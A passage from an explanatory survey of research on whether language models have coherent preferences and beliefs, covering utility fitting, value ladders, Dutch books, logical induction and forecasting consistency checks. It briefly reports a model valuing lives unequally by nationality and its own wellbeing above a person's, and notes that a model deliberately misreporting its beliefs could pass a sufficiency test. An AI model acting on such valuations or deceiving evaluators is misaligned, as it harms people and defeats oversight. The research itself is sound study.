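In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that the index averaged above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in comparable experiments. The result is now dated, and the test was not very demanding because it used two goods at a time and a fairly small number of budgets. Some sets of budgets cannot reveal inconsistent choices at all. If each budget is simply larger than the one before, an agent that spends all its money cannot violate GARP, whatever it buys.

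*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that later work found models rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It also points out that Afriat's theory is about a single agent with explicit budgets. Applying it to a language model means treating a prompt as the budget and a piece of text as the purchase.

Many researchers therefore use direct comparisons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured six conditions, mostly from the scores a model gives each possible answer before it picks one. Transitivity ranged from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Some models that nearly always had a preference still did not treat two identical portfolios alike.

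Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. Their tests worked as follows:

- *Completeness*: the model chooses between, say, $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then sees the same options in reverse order. It fails if it cannot compare them or if the order changes its choice.
- *Transitivity*: the model compares all three pairs in a set of three. One set contained a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
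- *Continuity*: the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch only once.
- *Independence*: the model compares two options, then compares them again after the tester has mixed the same third prize into both. One question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise.

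Models that reason before answering complied more with the requirements than models that answer immediately. Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for using models that answer immediately in economic settings, because they often fail even basic requirements.

The continuity and independence tests measure something different from what their names suggest. A finite test cannot detect violations of continuity. A model that switches back and forth is violating independence, which implies that a higher chance of the better prize is better. The instructions in both tests also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the questions had right answers. A model could easily choose a 67% chance of $30 over the same chance of $20 and still make the usual inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox.

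Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, strongly favoured a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over a bet for the same prize with an unknown chance. Many people share this preference. It violates Savage's axioms if the agent avoids the unknown bet whichever side it is offered, because the two sides can't both have a probability below one half. Andrews notes that weaker sets of axioms permit this preference, so whether it is a failure depends on the standard the tester chooses.

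### One ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by replying only "A" or "B". They presented each pair several times, in both orders, and used the replies to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

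They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with a variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If x averages one unit more than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Inconsistent answers therefore count as noise around one ranking.

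The fit improved with scale, and so did transitivity. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities, as with an election. In small scenarios where one state leads to another, larger models valued the first state more in line with the value of what it led to. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

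*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicated the fit in seven models newer than those of early 2025. It fitted the models' utilities in four areas and used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, with a minimum of 88.9%. The paper then used the utility rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

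### Seven steps of the same thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that such a fit shows coherent values. They reasoned that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a *ladder* of seven versions that vary one valued feature, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a clear improvement. After this process, 100 of the 146 ladders remained.

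The models then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. This gives 3,000 seven-point curves per model, one for each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement. A curve passes if the ladder statement's share of wins never falls as the statement improves, so even a drop from 50% at step four to 48% at step five is a failure.

On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Some of the results were:

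| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 worse. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini both with and without reasoning.

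When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 99% of the time. A model can therefore prefer step five to step four, yet choose step four over a statement from outside the ladder more often than it chooses step five over that statement.

The pass rate makes this look worse than it is, because each curve has six steps and one small dip fails the whole curve. If each step independently had a 0.92 probability of staying in order, only 61% of curves would pass. The average pass rate of 59.5% could therefore mean that about one step in twelve went wrong. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, it would be about one in seven. The rest of the data support this milder reading. A smooth rising line fitted the curves well, and a formula that used positions on the ladder predicted new choices much better than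 the same formula with the positions shuffled.

The measure can also overstate coherence. A completely flat curve passes, so a model that always chose the outside statement regardless of the ladder would score 100%. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat average curves. Some flatness is reasonable, because an outcome far better than anything on the ladder should be chosen every time, but the score alone does not show whether a model is coherent or just insensitive to the feature. Opus 4.6 may also have benefited from writing the ladders.

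### How both results can be true

The two teams measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples from 500 very different outcomes, many presumably far apart in utility. A slightly erratic agent will seldom produce a cycle among such outcomes. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together in utility, and the same agent could easily get them in the wrong order when it compares them with something else. A model may well rank outcomes reliably only when they differ greatly in utility.

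Ajayi and colleagues also cite a philosophical argument that utility functions are easy to come by, because one can always be fitted to a set of choices. This goes too far as an objection to the fit itself. With 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, a formula with two numbers per outcome could easily have failed to predict the choices it was not fitted to. But a good fit does not require anything we would call values. A program that always picked the outcome that came first alphabetically would produce no cycles and fit a utility function perfectly. It would fail the ladder test as soon as improving an outcome moved that outcome later in the alphabet.

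The fitted utilities show that one ranking summarises a model's choices over a fixed list of outcomes. The ladders test whether that ranking extends sensibly to new versions of the outcomes, but someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. Ajayi and colleagues can largely answer this objection with the models' own direct comparisons, though they acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

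The findings on scale conflict more directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with scale across 23 models, while Ajayi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This shows that scale does not guarantee coherence on ladders, but not that scale has no effect, since six of the sixteen configurations came from a single family. Ajayi and colleagues also suspect that developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, which would make the effect of size hard to separate from that of training.

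Researchers also disagree about whether noise explains models' inconsistent choices. If a model has one ranking and its errors are alike for every outcome, its choices should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in all the models and datasets it tested, and argues that several rankings predict choices better than one. This undermines the simplest noise explanation. It does not directly refute the formula of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows such violations because it gives each outcome its own variance.

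Whether a model's preferences count as coherent can also depend on how much noise the tester allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) fits a single ranking of seven moral principles to models' choices under two tolerances. For each pair of principles, the model must agree with the ranking at least half the time in the lenient version and at least 90% of the time in the strict version.

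### Forced choices

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot say that it has no preference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", the models chose one of these in 48.2% to 100% of the questions about what they valued. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) examined Mazeika and colleagues' result that models value lives in some countries above lives in others. A ranking of countries appeared when models answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but the scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale that included one.

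This objection is strong against the claim that the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues took growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the format rules out most ways of being undecided. The remaining way is to give contradictory answers. For example, a model that always picks option A scores 50% once the experimenters average over both orders of the options, so it looks indifferent. Tak and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a violation.

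The objection is weaker against the evidence for transitivity. Arbitrary answers to forced choices would contain many cycles, but the model's answers contain few. Something orders them, though it may be a slight association that would never affect what the model does when it has other options. "Depends" may also be the most sensible answer when a policy is described in too little detail, and a person who gives that answer might still have definite preferences once they knew more.

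### Preferences in a role

A language model can answer as a cautious accountant in one conversation and as a reckless gambler in the next. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them or put unrelated text before them, but these checks did not give the model a different role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context changes preferences that earlier work had attributed to the model itself.

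Other experiments had similar results. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as though it were mildly afraid, it stopped gambling altogether. This is a large change in preferences, but it is not in itself incoherent, since a person who never gambles can satisfy every axiom.

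Fixing one role for each batch of questions, as Andrews recommends, stops a tester from mistaking two characters for one confused agent, but it also limits the result to that role. The charity would want to know whether the agent's preferences are coherent when it acts as a booking agent, given the charity's instructions, and a test on parrots and property rights may not reveal much about that.

### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

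Most of these tests concern preferences alone, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can fit different preferences if the probabilities differ. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient who may be ill. If it puts the chance of illness at 50%, the recommendation makes sense as long as it rates missing an illness as at least as bad as treating a healthy person. If it puts the chance at 20%, it must rate missing an illness as at least four times as bad.

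A model can be asked for its probability, but the number it gives may be unrelated to its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the connection on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

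One test, called *sufficiency*, is whether a model's stated probability that a patient is ill contains all the information the model has about the patient's condition. If it does, the model's decision should add no further information. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for a group of patients. If those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, the model has used information that is missing from its stated probability. The other test is whether a higher stated probability makes the model more likely to choose actions that suit a patient who is ill.

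Neither test requires the experimenters to know the model's utility function, and both allow for some randomness in its choices. But the experimenters must assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. If it could also depend on the case description, a utility function that rewarded whatever the model did in each case would explain any choices it made, which is the individuation problem again.

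All sixteen combinations of model and task failed sufficiency, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Higher probabilities clearly moved choices in the right direction in nine combinations, and only one (Llama on fever) clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues warn that passing both tests would show only that a nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have acted in the same way. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass.

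*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs instead of relying on stated ones. It tested nine models in three areas (kidney disease, experimental results, and the party game Werewolf), and the most capable models violated sufficiency by less than 5% on average.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model programming work nine times in a row. The model could decline an offer, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so an agent that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever p is above 0.5. The experimenters chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them.

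Every model was overconfident. A model that put its chances of success at 0.8 would expect to make 60 cents a contract, but accepting every contract would make nothing on average. Yet the models' decisions were roughly those that would maximise expected utility *given their stated probabilities*. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The fault lay in the models' beliefs about themselves, so testing only whether their choices fitted those beliefs would have missed it.

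A stricter test would check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function explain all of a model's choices about uncertain payments. In 2015, the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition for this that, like Afriat's, applies to finite data. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had tested language models against it.

### Irrationality and misaligned values

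Coherence tests allow any utility function, so they cannot detect a model that pursues the wrong goal. Qian and He instead take the value function as given and measure how far a model's reasoning falls short of ideal.

Qian and He followed Tülu 3 8B, an open model, through three stages of training. On school mathematics problems, its shortfall fell from 0.412 after it had learned to imitate example answers to 0.142 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then to 0.139 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. On much harder competition problems, it stayed near 0.99. They conclude that aligning a model's values reduces irrationality without removing it. But training can change what a model is able to do as well as what it values, so these results do not isolate irrationality very well.

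The experiment with voting is more convincing. Llama 3.1 8B solved each problem in a standard mathematics test several times, and its most common answer was used as its final answer. Its shortfall fell from 0.451 with two attempts to 0.212 with 32. The model and its values were the same in both cases, so a large part of the shortfall must have come from how it reached its answers.

For conversation, the method depends heavily on the judge. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B had a shortfall of −0.002 when it judged the answers itself and 0.079 with an outside judge. The negative shortfall means that it scored slightly better than the model standing in for ideal reasoning. A true ideal could not score worse than the model under test, so the measure is only as reliable as the stand-in and the judge.

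### Coherent preferences can be terrible

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates from their fitted utilities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These numbers may depend heavily on the forced-choice format, but a model that really had such preferences and always acted on them would violate none of the axioms.

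Andrews proposes penalising incoherence in training, for example with a penalty equal to 1 minus the cost efficiency index. If a model treats all lives as equal in half of its answers and favours one country in the rest, the penalty would push it to settle on one policy. Either policy would remove the conflict, including always favouring that country. Andrews therefore presents such penalties as an addition to other training signals.

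## Logical consistency and coherent probabilities

Penalizing conflicting purchases would not correct the muddled agent's error, which is in its beliefs. It believed both that the meeting was on Tuesday and that arriving on Wednesday would be on time.

An agent's beliefs are *consistent* if they could all be true together. They are *closed under consequence* if they include everything that follows logically from them. Beliefs can have either property without the other. If an agent believes only that the meeting is on Tuesday, its beliefs are consistent but not closed, because it does not also believe that the meeting is on Tuesday or Friday. If an agent believed every sentence, its beliefs would be closed but inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent with inconsistent beliefs that drew every possible conclusion from them would end up believing every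 sentence.

*Logical omniscience* means knowing every logical truth and everything that follows from what one knows. A logically omniscient agent that knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can always force a win. Standard decision theory assumes that rational agents are logically omniscient, although no person or computer is.

### Why logic does not settle what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against the seemingly obvious rule that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. He argued that it confuses logic with reasoning. Logic describes relations among propositions, whereas reasoning is a process of changing one's mind, in which people drop beliefs as well as add them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* collects the main objections to the rule, most of which come from Harman.

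A rule that agents ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs can give the wrong result. Suppose a booking agent believes that all Tuesday meetings are online and that this meeting is on Tuesday. It follows that nobody needs a travel ticket. But the invitation gives a street address, so the agent should give up one of its two beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. John Broome adds that every statement follows from itself, so under this rule an agent that believes without evidence that the nearest airport has closed ought to believe it.

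The rule is also far too demanding. "The flight leaves at nine" implies "the flight leaves at nine or it is raining in Paris", along with infinitely many other conclusions of this kind. Harman thought that a sensible reasoner avoids cluttering its memory with them. Other conclusions are interesting but too hard to derive, such as a theorem of arithmetic whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Checking whether one's beliefs are consistent can be just as hard.

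Philosophers have looked for a better *bridge principle*, one that connects facts about what follows from what with norms about belief. In 2004 John MacFarlane sorted the candidates by three features. A principle can concern what people ought to believe, what they may believe, or what they have some reason to believe. It can be about believing the conclusion or only about not disbelieving it. And the "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and the conclusion separately, or to the combination. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles, and each has a version restricted to implications that the person knows about. Two of them show how much the choice matters:

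- If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion.
- You ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving a conclusion that you know follows from them.

The agent with the street address can satisfy the second principle by dropping a premise. The principle does not support the groundless belief about the airport. It also requires nothing about cheese or undiscovered proofs, because an agent that has never considered a statement does not disbelieve it.

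Harman also doubted that logic has any special role here. Someone who believes that a suitcase is red but denies that it is coloured makes the same kind of mistake as someone who breaks a rule of logic, even though this implication depends on what colours are. The simplest reply is to agree. The muddled agent's notes also conflict only given a fact about the calendar, and it would be odd to excuse the agent for that reason.

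### The preface paradox

Even the second principle has trouble with a case that David Makinson described in 1965. An author has carefully checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that surely remain. The author therefore believes every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet the author seems reasonable.

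Suppose the book contains 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the author should be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. If instead all 300 claims came from one source and were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true would be 99%. For an ordinary book, which has many sources and some shared assumptions, the chance is probably somewhere between these two figures.

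Many philosophers have tried to explain the paradox away, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy no attempt has won general agreement. MacFarlane accepts the conflict and thinks the book's author has an obligation to be consistent and an obligation to be modest, and cannot meet both. This is hard to believe, since the author does not appear to have done anything wrong. A milder view is that the author has some reason to believe the whole book is true, but stronger reason to expect a mistake. Others deny that believing many separate claims gives anyone even a weak reason to believe them all together.

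Henry Kyburg and David Christensen are among those who reject the demand for consistency. Inconsistency is a drawback, because at least one of the beliefs must be false, but the author could restore consistency only by giving up a well-supported claim or a well-supported doubt. Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran have proposed a weaker requirement. Roughly, beliefs are acceptable as long as no other set of verdicts on the same statements would be at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in some. The author's beliefs meet this requirement. Each of the 301, including the one in the preface, is more likely to be true than false, so reversing any of them would raise the expected number of mistakes. Any other set of verdicts would therefore be less accurate in at least one possible case.

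The most common response outside this debate is to replace belief with degrees of belief. An author who gives each claim a probability of 0.99 and the whole book 0.05 has nothing to apologise for. Hartry Field turned this idea into a bridge principle. If a conclusion C follows from premises A₁ to Aₙ, then a person's degrees of belief should satisfy

P(C) ≥ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

The doubt about a valid argument's conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about its premises. With two premises at 0.99, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.98. With a hundred such premises, the minimum falls to zero. A lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner reaches this minimum, because each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing but they cannot all lose. With 300 premises, the formula gives a minimum of −2, which places no restriction on the conclusion.

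Some philosophers conclude that probability theory supplies all the consistency requirements on rational belief and that logic adds none. Harman doubted that ordinary people have numerical degrees of belief, and suggested that a stronger belief may just be one that is harder to give up. Someone testing a language model doesn't have to choose between these views, because models assert things outright in some answers and state probabilities in others. The tester can check the assertions for logical consistency and the probabilities for coherence.

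### Dutch books

Probabilities must follow three rules:

- Every probability is between 0 and 1.
- A statement that has to be true has a probability of 1.
- If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The rules of probability imply that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A further rule defines conditional probability: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). An agent's probabilities are coherent if they all fit into one assignment that obeys these rules.

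In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected these rules with betting. An agent that gives a flight a 0.6 chance of being late should regard 60 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the flight is late. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. De Finetti proved that a finite list of probabilities is coherent if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against it.

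Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, illustrate this with two events, exactly one of which will happen. Suppose the booking agent gives "late" a probability of 0.6 and "not late" 0.5. A trader sells it a ticket on each event, for 60 cents and 50 cents, that pays $1 if the event happens. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends $1.10 and gets back $1. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the trader would have bought the tickets from the agent instead.

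One half of the theorem, that coherent probabilities never allow a Dutch book, is easy to prove. If an agent's probabilities are coherent, every bet at its own prices has an average profit of zero according to those probabilities, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero cannot lose in every possible case. The other half, that every incoherent list allows a Dutch book, is harder to prove. Its proof also shows that the largest profit a trader can guarantee, per dollar of prize money at stake, equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. Here the trader makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 5 cents per dollar, and moving each probability by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them coherent.

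The theorem is about prices, and applying it to beliefs requires a further assumption. A cautious person who thinks a delay 60% likely might not pay 60 cents for the ticket, and most people never meet such a trader. A separate argument relies on accuracy instead of bets. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the flight is late, the agent's forecasts of 0.6 for late and 0.5 for not late score 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, while the adjusted forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405. If it isn't late, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605. The coherent forecasts score better either way, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 proof that a suitable adjustment always improves the score, whatever happens.

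Coherence, like consistency, is a requirement on beliefs, and consistency is the limiting case in which an agent gives every statement a probability of 1 or 0. Those probabilities are coherent exactly when all the statements the agent accepts and the negations of all those it rejects could be true together. Coherence also provides the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility. It doesn't constrain preferences, so two coherent agents with the same probabilities can want opposite things. It also doesn't require an agent to use its probabilities when it chooses.

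Coherent probabilities can also be poor forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Doing without logical omniscience

Nobody can be coherent about everything, because the rules of probability assume logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

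The usual probability rules suit uncertainty about the world, which evidence can reduce. An agent that has not seen a coin land cannot work out the result by thinking. But an agent can be uncertain about a digit of π only because it hasn't done the calculation. Standard decision theory uses the same probability rules, so it does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty. The charity's booking agent has to search the timetable to find out whether any itinerary with fewer than three connections reaches the meeting on time, while an ideal expected utility maximiser given the complete timetable would know at once.

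An obvious fix is to apply the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. Ian Hacking suggested something like this in 1967, but this fix doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof, when they are most useful.

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, replace omniscience with a limit on the people trying to exploit the agent. Their setting has three parts:

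- A slow process proves theorems and publishes more of them each day. They compare it to mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to an official database.
- The reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each statement it has considered. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true.
- Traders buy and sell shares at those prices. Each trader is a program that must decide on its trades in *polynomial time*, which roughly means that its calculations do not grow explosively from day to day.

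A trader exploits a reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can exploit it. This excludes traders that would need to prove a very difficult theorem in a short time, so the reasoner need not have proved the theorem either.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer program can meet this standard. For any one trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain by trading.

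The reasoner then learns many things before it can prove them. If no fast program can find a pattern in the late digits of π, the reasoner's probability that a given late digit is a 7 approaches 10%. If a program's outputs always fall in some range, the reasoner eventually expects this of outputs it has not had time to compute. In the limit, its probabilities are fully coherent. A shorter account by the same researchers, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning.

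However, all these guarantees concern only the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so no finite test could show that a real system fails the standard. The program is also extremely inefficient and has no way of selecting which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their result theoretically interesting but impractical, which seems right. The result does show that an agent can be uncertain about mathematics without being irrational.

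Practical tests of coherence use small groups of related statements because the computation is manageable for groups of at most three or four. A computer can quickly find the best Dutch book from a list of every possible combination of outcomes, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions already have more than a million combinations. Dragonevskiy notes that checking an arbitrary collection of statements for full coherence is NP-complete, and no one knows a reliably fast method for such problems.

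### Ten checks on AI forecasters

A tester can check whether forecasts for 2028 are coherent without waiting until 2028. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had a language model write logically related versions, and asked a forecasting model each question separately. Their ten checks included whether the probabilities of a question and its negation added up to 1, whether a reworded question got the same probability, and whether P(A) × P(B given A) equaled P(A and B). They counted a failure whenever a group of answers was at least as incoherent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

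The models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the market questions, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks. It failed only 24% of the checks on "A and B", but that check allows a range of answers, whereas the negation check allows only one.

Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. On the market questions, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional probability check and 0.62 for all ten checks combined. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores. The individual checks were less dependable. The negation check, for example, had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

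Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by making its forecasts coherent. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the coherent set of answers closest to the ones it gave, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecasts more coherent on the check used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy.

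This is consistent with the proof about Brier scores, which concerns the total over all the related answers. If the agent's forecast of a late flight drops from 0.6 to 0.55 and the flight is late, that forecast gets worse. The gain comes from the other forecast, which falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but nobody asked for that one. Training for accuracy instead may work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast outcomes accurately and found that it also became more coherent, without being trained for coherence.

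### Fourteen questions about one stock

Each of the ten checks detects a particular kind of conflict, so a set of forecasts could pass them all and still be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar instead searched for the best possible Dutch book against all of a model's forecasts about a stock.

They picked two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns, measured in units of the stock's usual daily variation, into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation.

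In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, for a total of 0.7833. But it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1, which covers the same outcomes. A trader can buy $1 tickets on the two narrow ranges from the model for a total of 78.33 cents and sell it a $1 ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of the tickets' combined $3 face value. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 each and reducing the third by the same amount would make the forecasts coherent.

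Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including five from Anthropic's Claude family, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several other open models. The average guaranteed profit was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 0.2 cents per dollar. It was highest for Mistral Small 3.2, another open model, at about 20 cents. The newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B.

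The models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency, with average Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157, but the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.91). The narrow range of Brier scores may reflect the subject as much as the models, because next-day stock returns are hard to predict. That difficulty limits how much forecasters can differ in accuracy, but not how badly they can contradict themselves. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would have improved their Brier scores.

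Most of the further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B:

- Asking about all 14 events in one conversation made the incoherence almost disappear.
- Adding questions about two stocks together, or about several days together, increased it.
- Showing how often past returns had fallen into each range reduced it, but telling the model to count them itself increased it.
- Irrelevant remarks from the customer, such as having had coffee or a phone battery at 70%, mostly increased it, in some cases about tenfold.

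Random variation explains little of this incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Incoherence was also about four times as large for questions about dates two, five or ten years after the forecast.

### The same question in another conversation

Filbry and colleagues compared separate and shared conversations using 30 sets of questions about politics, technology and other future events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own conversation, a trader could make a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set shared a conversation, this fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. The models could apparently apply the rules of probability, but only to answers in the same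 conversation.

A model's lack of memory across conversations does not fully explain the result, because a person with fixed opinions could answer 14 strangers coherently without remembering any of them. Dragonevskiy offers an explanation based on how language models learn. Suppose half of a training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A perfect imitator of this text would give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked formally, because a formal question suggests the first author, and 0.4 when asked informally. A trader could sell it a ticket on the claim for 60 cents using formal language, buy the ticket back for 40 cents using informal language, and keep 20 cents.

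Both answers are correct as predictions of what the text contains. But they are unsuitable for a customer, because the customer's choice of words is not evidence about the claim. More data would not help, because the imitator is already perfect. However, the proof applies to a model that only imitates text. Companies train their products further, so the proof does not show that a commercial model must have this fault.

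In Dragonevskiy's experiments on small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), a trader could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar from inconsistent answers to reworded and negated questions. Training against a simulated trader cut the profit from negation about a hundredfold. But the 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent partly by becoming almost certain of its answers to most questions.

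### Learning from evidence

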